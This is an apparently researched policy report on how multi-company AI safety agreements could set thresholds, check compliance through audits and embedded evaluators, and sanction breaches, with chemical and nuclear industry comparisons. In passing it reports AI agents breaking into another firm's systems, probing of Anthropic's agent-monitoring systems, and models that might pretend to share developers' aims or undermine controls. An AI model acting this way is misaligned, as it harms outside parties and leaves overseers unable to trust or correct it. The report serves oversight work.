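| Duty | Not to use a new model to help build the next frontier models for 60 to 90 days | Not to go beyond a threshold until the company shows that its safeguards are sufficient |
| Trigger | A "much more capable" model | A model that reaches the threshold |
| Measure | Not specified | Perplexity, alongside other tests |
| Exceptions | Safety work | Not specified |
| Outsiders | A law would bind every frontier company | Shared standards, with no specific role for government |
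| Revision | A qualified agency could extend the wait | Limits rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve |

A waiting period is easier to check than a threshold because it ends on a known day, but it ends whether or not the company has learned anything. A threshold is more closely tied to the danger because it holds until somebody has evidence that it is safe to continue, however long that takes.

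Amodei's proposed waiting period still needs a baseline. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the wait would apply to a "much more capable" model. Suppose an agency defined this as a gain of 10 points on a test over the company's previous model. A company could then train three models, each 6 points better than the last, and never have to wait, although the third would be 18 points better than the model it started from. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the company's last one that went through a waiting period.

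The exception for safety work may be harder to write. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's 14-day rule lets the company itself decide what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work. Some work is both. A model that finds errors in training code makes the next model more reliable and probably more capable. A clause could list the permitted projects in advance or have an embedded evaluator approve them, though this would slow the work somewhat.

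The length of the wait also matters. Anthropic may extend its 14-day wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But by Gould and Bostock's estimates, even a 60-day wait would not give a company much more time for safety research.

Amodei also wants capability thresholds, which he prefers to limits on computing power. He would block the training or deployment of models that reach them "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him. He would let an agency set the thresholds.

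OpenAI has been more specific about the measure but has not set a value either. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants a first limit that companies will not cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's monitors of a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named no first limit and no date. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

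### What perplexity measures

Pacing depends on being able to specify a level of capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level are developed. OpenAI proposes perplexity as the scale for measuring that level.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, in text it did not see during training. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

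log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%, its log-perplexity is about 0.92. Its perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability for the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He favors the measure partly for this reason, since ordinary tests only cover abilities that somebody thought to look for. Those tests also stop being informative once models get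 nearly everything right.

Comparing these scores across companies is difficult, partly because each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models process the same passage of 1,000 bytes (units of stored text). One splits it into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, so its total over the passage is 200. The other uses 200 longer tokens and scores 0.95, for a total of 190. The second model predicted the passage better, although its score per token looks worse. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has suggested dividing the total by the number of bytes instead of tokens, which would solve this part of the problem.

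The choice of text also affects the score. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which competitors cannot normally use. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft, which had OpenAI's permission and divides text the same way, reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies would need a common text that stays secret, since a model that had trained on it would get a misleadingly good score. Even then, a model trained mostly on code would do better on code than an equally capable model that was not.

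Perplexity also doesn't capture what a company does after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are nearly three years apart and OpenAI taught its models to reason step by step in between. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, and OpenAI proposes also using other tests.

Equal steps on the scale may not mean equal steps in ability either. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects small improvements near that limit to reflect larger gains in intelligence, so evenly spaced thresholds would allow increasingly large jumps in ability as scores approach it.

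Zvi thinks the scores are useful even if only models from the same company can be compared. Each company could publish its own series of scores on a fixed text, and a sudden improvement would serve as a warning to everyone else. Amodei has also welcomed the measure as a step towards a common one. A joint limit would require scores that are comparable across companies, because a company whose method understated its models' performance would get more room than its rivals. Once a limit applied, companies would also have a reason to choose text on which their models did badly.

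### Rewriting a vague promise

The White House accord calls for controls to ensure that "any issues are promptly identified and resolved". A company that took two months to notice a break-in by its own agents could still call that prompt. A testable version, limited to break-ins, might read:

> From 1 March 2027, each signatory will record every action its AI agents take on computer systems outside the company, and will review the records within 7 days. If an agent has entered a system without the owner's permission, the signatory will shut down that agent within 24 hours of the review, notify the owner and the external auditor within 72 hours, and publish an account of the incident within 15 days. The auditor may let the signatory withhold, for up to 90 days, technical details that would help attackers. These duties apply whatever competitors do. The signatories may change them once a year,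 after 60 days' public notice, and no change affects earlier incidents.

The clause needs no baseline because it doesn't measure improvement. The seven-day review matters because if the deadlines ran only from the day a company discovered a problem, a company could avoid missing them by rarely looking for problems.

The new wording is narrower than the old. If an agent tricked another firm's employee into sending it confidential files, the new clause might not apply, because the agent might never have entered that firm's systems. The old wording, "any issues", plainly would apply. The new clause also treats a harmless mistake like an attack. A company would have to shut down an agent that accidentally opened a badly secured web page, even if a customer depended on that agent.

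Precise terms can also encourage firms to do only what the text requires. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it. Keeping the accord's general promise next to the detailed clause would help with unforeseen incidents, though only the detailed clause would be easy to test.

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends loose commitments for a young field. Companies can try out an unfinished rule, see what goes wrong and improve it, much as they do with their products. Waiting for rigorous rules could take decades. Karnofsky suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve the questions they have left open. His argument is more persuasive for capability thresholds, where nobody yet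 knows the right number, than for a deadline to report a break-in.

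## How compliance is checked

Checking whether a firm has kept a promise takes four steps: recording what the firm did, inspecting the records, judging them against the promise, and telling the other signatories or the public the result. A clause that gives a company 72 hours to report a break-in, for example, is of little use if nobody can find out when the break-in happened.

For the inquiry into the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits, examine transcripts of what its agents had done. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. It received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps.

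The team could not read everything, so it left much of the analysis to AI agents. It warned that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of the three researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. OpenAI then redacted nonpublic information from the report. The researchers also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Despite these faults, the inquiry gave the public a better account than OpenAI's own.

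### Five ways to check

Those who write an agreement can choose among five methods of checking, or combine them.

| Method | What the checker sees | Independence from the firm | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Everything the firm knows | None | As fast as the firm likes |
| Public scorecard | What firms publish or tell the scorers | High | Months or years |
| Outside audit | Internal records within an agreed scope | Moderate, since the firm usually picks the auditor | Weeks or months |
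| Embedded evaluators | Internal tools, staff and unreleased models | Moderate, for the same reason | Potentially while training is under way |
| Government inspection | Whatever the law lets officials demand | High, unless politics interferes | Slow to set up, then variable |

Late detection makes cheating more attractive, and audits can be too slow to keep up with AI development. Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models in February 2026. In May, METR (2026) posted an outside review of the report's section on AI that automates research. By then, a company may be close to releasing its next model. Even so, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the two had discussed.

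Governments can demand records that a company would rather keep private, and the European Commission has had this power under the AI Act since August 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before release only if the developers let it. The Trump administration had blocked US companies from giving the institute early access, but lifted the block on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Around 400 scientists called that week for an international body that would keep a registry of serious security incidents and eventually make it public. A registry would help with the last of the four steps, because companies now decide whom to tell about most incidents.

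### How well companies kept their White House promises

The most thorough scorecard of a multi-firm AI agreement is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers the eight commitments made in 2023. The researchers split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits which employees can reach its model weights. They searched for public documents, up to the end of 2024, in which each company showed that it met the indicators. A company's score is the percentage of indicators for which they found enough evidence.

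The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Companies that signed earlier generally scored higher.

| When the companies signed | Number of companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13% |

Apple had less than six months before scoring ended. The other two groups each had more than 15 months, so Wang and colleagues doubt that time explains the gap between those two. They suspect the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of the difference is unrelated to the agreement. Some later signatories also do little model development, so a promise to guard model weights doesn't fit them well.

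The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for sharing safety practices, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. The forum publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments, which may have helped. But its members are also among the largest and richest developers, and would probably have scored well without the guidance.

Scores varied even more by commitment. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, though some got full scores because they made no models that generate either. The eight companies that did still averaged 84%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

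A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has some reason not to describe how it guards its weights. That reason doesn't apply to the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws, because outsiders need to know about a reward scheme to use it. Companies averaged 34% on that promise, and half scored zero.

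Public evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time before discussing their differences. Two people guessing would have agreed about half the time. The vague wording of the commitments caused much of the disagreement. One indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, which is OpenAI's entire lead over Anthropic.

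The scores also measure compliance rather than ambition, since a company got the same credit for a practice it would have adopted anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future agreements require each company to report, perhaps six months after signing, what it did to meet each promise. These reports could also show whether the agreement changed what companies did.

### The Seoul promise and questionnaires

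The promise companies made at Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. Twenty companies had joined by February 2025, but METR counted only twelve published policies that December, so at least eight signatories had no policy that METR recognised. Even if those eight included all four companies that joined in February, at least four of the original sixteen had missed the deadline by about ten months. The count does not show whether companies with published policies follow them.

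Scorers can learn more by asking companies directly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, sent them a questionnaire and published the replies. OpenAI answered that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidate. It said these testers included METR, Apollo Research, and the American and British government institutes. This is still self-reporting, but a company that names its testers risks being contradicted by them if it exaggerates.

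### How embedded evaluators work

An embedded evaluator can examine much of what scorecards don't cover. The company and the evaluator first agree on what to examine and what the evaluator may publish. The evaluator's staff then work in the company's offices, using its equipment. They test models, including some that aren't yet available to the public, read records of the models' training, and talk to the people who trained them. After they draft a report, the company asks them to remove confidential details, and they publish the rest.

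Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can use internal systems roughly as Anthropic's risk assessors do, but have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

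Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. No other evaluator has terms this good so far. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and those on the lowest investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

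Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider can, so regulators station examiners inside it to catch dangerous bets early. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator that the bank did not choose and that can order it to change, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can only publish. Being able to publish does give METR one advantage over American bank examiners, whose findings are mostly confidential.

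Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, while six people at an AI company will spend most of their time just keeping up with documents. The Hugging Face inquiry supports this objection. But a small team can find a lot if it looks in the right place. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and, METR reports, found several new vulnerabilities.

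### What OpenAI promised and what it agreed to

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and Transluce, another non-profit lab, will judge how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

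The terms of two of these agreements are public enough to compare with Anthropic's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Conversations with staff | Open, apart from a few subjects | With pre-approved staff, and others on request | With researchers OpenAI makes available |
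| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Needs confirmation of what employees say | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, who called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted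 to quietly walk back.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The first agreements fall well short of what Altman promised, but they may be a cautious start, since Transluce plans a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

Apollo can publish an employee's statement, such as an engineer's claim that a monitor was switched off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. This protects OpenAI from careless gossip, but the company can also decline to confirm a true statement. Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will likewise publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too much.

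Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but less so for a finding that a company skipped a promised test, and a long enough delay could keep that finding from the public until after a model's release. An agreement could set a maximum delay for each kind of finding.

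The four assignments also don't cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This gap matters for agreements between firms because an assessor could find a model well behaved without learning that the company had broken a commitment. OpenAI said the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They do cover some of the controls the accord calls for, since Apollo will examine whether OpenAI would notice a model that worked against it.

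The choice of what to examine also matters. If one of a company's 20 training runs went badly wrong, an evaluator who picks five at random has a 25% chance of including it, but a company that picks the five can leave it out. OpenAI's largest run is a sensible place for METR to start, but METR will learn little about the other runs from it.

### Who chooses the evaluators

Companies have so far chosen their own evaluators and bargained hard over what those evaluators may publish. In September, Amodei said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for the Indian Express report. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators.

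Anthropic said this was not true of all its talks. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they had learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Redaction can still remove a lot, because the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones that show how dangerous a model is.

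Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill may also censor themselves. METR and Redwood, to their credit, acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected some of their decisions in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings. But they are among the most respected evaluators in the field, and a newer organisation with fewer other clients would presumably feel more pressure.

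Rules about money address only part of this problem, because an evaluator that accepts no money can still lose its access. Anthropic requires that its evaluators own no shares in it and do not depend on it financially, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing power, equipment and office space. Goodfire's work, by contrast, will be read mainly by OpenAI's own researchers. Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but rivals could hardly rely on it to tell them whether OpenAI was keeping an agreement.

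Companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor. Anthropic keeps its model architecture off limits partly for this reason. The METR team there is not allowed to share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. One proposal in the October talks would have barred people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

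A joint agreement would be harder to check if no assessor could work with more than one signatory, because somebody needs to be able to compare them. One organisation can work with several rivals if the companies cooperate. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited written reasoning. Readers could not see the redacted material, but METR had seen it and stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

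A multi-firm agreement could take the choice of evaluator away from each company. Signatories might pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign evaluators for fixed terms so that no company could drop one for writing a critical report. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord calls for an outside auditor or evaluator but does not specify how to conduct the reviews, so it guarantees none of these conditions.

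### Which promises can be checked now

Even a perfectly independent evaluator can check some promises far better than others.

| Promise | Evidence needed | Can anyone check it today? |
|---|---|---|
| To publish a safety framework | The document and its date | Yes, from outside |
| To wait before using a new model for research | Records of who used the model, and for what | Mostly, from inside the company |
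| To stay below a limit on training compute | Records of chips and training runs | Partly, because a secret run might leave no record |
| To release only safe models | Tests and expert judgement | Only in part, because tests find faults more easily than they rule them out |

Anyone can check a published document and keep old copies to catch later changes. This is how a journalist at Obsolete noticed that Anthropic had replaced a promise about its safety levels. Checking whether a company does what its document says usually requires access to its internal records.

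Embedded evaluators are well placed to check a waiting period. If a company promises not to use a new model for capabilities research for 14 days, its systems should record when employees first got access and which projects used the model. An evaluator could inspect those logs and interview a few engineers. The hard cases would be disputes over what counts as safety work, and data that the model produced during the wait but that researchers later used for another purpose.

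A limit on compute is harder to check, although the arithmetic is simple. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ calculations, and a chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Then 30,000 chips would reach the cap in

10²⁶ / (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days.

An inspector who can count the chips and read the electricity meter can tell how much training would have been possible. But the same chips are also used to answer customers' questions, so the inspector needs records of what they were doing. The inspector can test those records by taking two copies of a model that the company saved a few hours apart, repeating the training from the first copy, and checking whether the result matches the second. A match is good evidence that the company described that stretch of training correctly, but the test would not reveal an undeclared run, perhaps on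 rented chips in another country. Monitoring devices attached to the chips could help if the chips' owner could not tamper with the devices.

A promise to release only safe models is the hardest to check, because no number of successful tests can prove that a model is safe. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate in similar situations is below about 0.3%. At that rate, the model could still fail about 3,000 times in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which evaluators cannot take for granted. One of Anthropic's conditions for evaluators is that they can recognise when a test has gone wrong, for example because the model is only pretending to share its developer's aims.

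Evaluators can make the question more manageable by splitting it up. Apollo will assess separately whether training encouraged OpenAI's models to undermine their controls, whether tests can provoke them to try, whether they have tried during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal an attempt. An evaluator can find evidence against a reassuring answer to any of these questions, but somebody still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

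An agreement can also replace the promise of safety with one that is easier to check, such as a promise to get an independent evaluator's written opinion before each release and publish it. Outsiders could then see at once whether a company had complied. But a company could comply and still release a model that the evaluator considered dangerous, unless the agreement also required it to delay the release after an unfavourable opinion.

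## What happens to a firm that breaks the agreement

An evaluator who catches a company breaking its promise achieves little if the company faces no sanction. A sanction is any harm a signatory suffers for breaking an agreement, ranging from embarrassment in front of other chief executives to the closure of a power station.

### How large a penalty has to be

A firm that cares only about money will keep its promise if

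p · F > G

To deter a breach, the penalty must satisfy pF > G, where G is what the firm would gain from the breach, F is the penalty, and p is the chance that the firm will have to pay it. Suppose a breach is worth $500 million, perhaps because skipping a promised test gets a model to customers a few weeks early. If the firm sees a 25% chance of getting caught, and firms that get caught always pay, the penalty must exceed $500 million ÷ 0.25, or $2 billion. If only half of the firms that get caught end up paying, p falls to 12.5% and the penalty must exceed $4 billion.

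If a firm would gain $500 million by breaking the agreement and has a 25% chance of having to pay a penalty, the penalty must exceed $2 billion to deter it. Few penalties for AI companies are close to that size. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which at the same odds deters only breaches worth less than $250,000. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover reaches $2 billion only for companies with a turnover above about $67 billion. Making the firm hand back its profit is not enough either, because it would still have a 75% chance of keeping the $500 million.

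Better checking can reduce the penalty needed to deter a violation. If the chance of getting caught rose to 80%, any penalty above $625 million would be enough.

A fine may not deter a company that expects its lead to decide the race, but the penalty could instead be a suspension of its work. If a secret training run gains the company one month and has a 25% chance of discovery, the suspension would have to last more than four months to deter it. Suspensions hurt most in a competitive industry, because rivals keep working. But someone needs the power to order one, and the European Commission's powers cover only the European market.

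### The sanctions available

| Sanction | Who applies it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Evaluators, journalists, campaigners | Customers may not know or care |
| Expulsion | The other signatories | The firm may be better off outside |
| Contract damages | A court or arbitrator | The other side has to prove its loss |
| Dearer insurance | Insurers | The firm must need the insurance |
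| Loss of government business | Public buyers | The government may need the product |
| Liability for deceiving the public | Regulators and state attorneys general | Somebody must have made a misleading statement |

Expulsion can even reward a firm, because it turns the firm into a free rider. In the earlier example of six firms sharing the cost of a target, being expelled would have tripled a firm's gain, as long as the other five kept to the agreement.

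Signatories to a contract can claim damages from a firm that breaks it, as the unions did when they took two clothing brands to arbitration over factories in Bangladesh. But American courts generally award only what the other side lost, and they refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above a reasonable estimate of that loss. They would therefore probably not enforce a contract between AI companies that set the penalty at four times what a firm gained by breaking it. It would also be hard to estimate how much one company lost because another skipped a safety test.

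A public authority can go further, as the Dutch did by writing a firm's promise into its operating permit. The American chemical and nuclear power industries show how much difference such an authority can make.

### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

The main US chemical trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme in October 1989. An accident in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry in polls fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Members had to follow more than 100 management practices and send the association a yearly self-assessment signed by their chief executive. Each firm set its own targets and could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper.

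The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had not expelled any by 2000, when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. One board member described the approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist. King and Lenox point out that competition law often limits the penalties rivals can impose on one another.

The study covered 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that plants must report to the government. It weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Firms that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than their peers, and after joining they improved more slowly than firms outside it.

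When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms or plants, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few firms that joined late or left early, so it could easily miss an effect. They were more confident that the programme had not made members improve faster. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before while members kept to about their earlier pace, perhaps because campaigners had turned their attention to firms without the industry's badge.

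A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found a worse result. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase equalled about four years of normal progress. Firms that chose to join may have differed from others in ways that also affected their pollution, so the study predicted membership from other facts, such as whether a firm already belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that long-standing association members would not have polluted more for some other reason.

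*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for safety. Membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69%. A different method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66, but even that avoided losses of $180 million a year.

The code had no penalties and reduced accidents but not pollution, probably because an explosion destroys the firm's own plant, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. Firms may have followed the code's advice where it saved them money and neglected it elsewhere. If so, AI companies would probably follow shared advice on protecting their models from theft more readily than advice on dangers that mainly threaten outsiders.

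From 2005 the association required members to have outsiders certify their compliance, which should have helped if the main problem was that nobody checked. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using a sample of 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) also found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

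Certification may have come too late to enforce much. According to Quality Digest, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond what the law required in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002, because regulation had caught up. An inspector who confirms that a firm follows such a code mostly confirms that it obeys the law. The studies of certification therefore suggest that auditing is unlikely to make an agreement work if it requires little and has no penalties, but they don't show that outside checks are useless.

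### The nuclear institute

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, in 1979 after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Like the chemical association, it was a private body that the industry paid for. But a power company that ignored INPO faced pressure from several sources.

Experts from INPO and other power companies inspect every American reactor about every two years and give their findings to the plant's chief executive in person, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. INPO also rated each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives had to attend a meeting to discuss the evaluations of one another's plants. Insurers took the ratings into account when they set premiums, so a bad rating could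 be expensive as well as embarrassing. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could also shut a plant down.

People in the industry have tended to credit chief executives for INPO's success. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but knew less about its coal plants. The history of one plant casts doubt on Claims Journal's conclusion that private criticism by peers, rather than federal authority and costly penalties, made INPO work.

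### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the company's board a history of its problems. The company's president, Austin, then forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984, INPO found clear evidence of declining performance at the plant and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant its lowest rating, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Pate met the chief executive privately in April 1986 and wrote again in May. In June the NRC imposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of operator errors. INPO raised the plant's rating to 4 that autumn.

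On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after reports that operators had been sleeping on shift. The company's own investigation heard allegations that essentially every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive at some time in the preceding months. Some had played video games. INPO's inspectors had found poor supervision and bad attitudes but had apparently not learned how serious the problems were. When Pate asked to see the investigation's records that December, the company at first resisted.

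The shutdown did not immediately change the managers' minds. In October 1987 the chief executive asked INPO's inspectors, in effect, why they were still reporting problems when the company had just reorganised. By then Pate had bypassed the chief executive and taken the matter to a committee of the board. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert records that Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, after Pate's criticisms became public. The NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988) reports that by April the company had a new chief executive, who agreed that the shutdown had been necessary.

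The NRC approved a restart in 1989. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million in repairs, replacement electricity and its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The fine was the largest in the NRC's history but was at most 0.5% of the total. The company also tried to recover some of the cost of replacement electricity from its customers. Opponents filed objections, and the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission ordered the company to reduce the charge, according to the commission's 1987 documents. A penalty deters a firm much less if the firm can pass it on to its customers.

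INPO detected the decline more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings failed because the chief executive did not accept them, and only the regulator, the NRC, could make ignoring them expensive. After the shutdown, INPO's criticism helped prevent the company from blaming everything on the operators. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC shut the plant in one of those cases.

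### Why the nuclear model may not fit AI

American power companies mostly had local monopolies at regulated prices, so they rarely competed for customers. A company could tell its neighbours how it had fixed a faulty valve, or spend an extra month on repairs, without losing business to them. AI companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and a company that delays by a month can lose its lead. They are also less willing than the power companies were to let a rival's engineers inspect their operations.

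King and Lenox suggest that INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care did not partly because of the lack of competition, the smaller number of companies, and the regulator's ability to punish those that ignored the institute. Few companies develop frontier AI, but the United States has no regulator that can close an AI company's training operation as the NRC closed Peach Bottom.

Offshore oil drilling is closer to AI in that oil companies compete. BP paid a $290,000 fine after a corroded pipe flooded a North Sea platform with gas in 2003. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010. The US Oil Spill Commission, which investigated the blowout, wrote in *Changing Business as Usual* that the industry would not adequately reduce the risk of accidents without effective government oversight. Its co-chair, Bill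 Reilly, still wanted an oil industry body like the nuclear industry's INPO. According to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010), Reilly said a regulator would have to back the body very strongly, and the commission considered passing the body's evaluations to insurers and officials.

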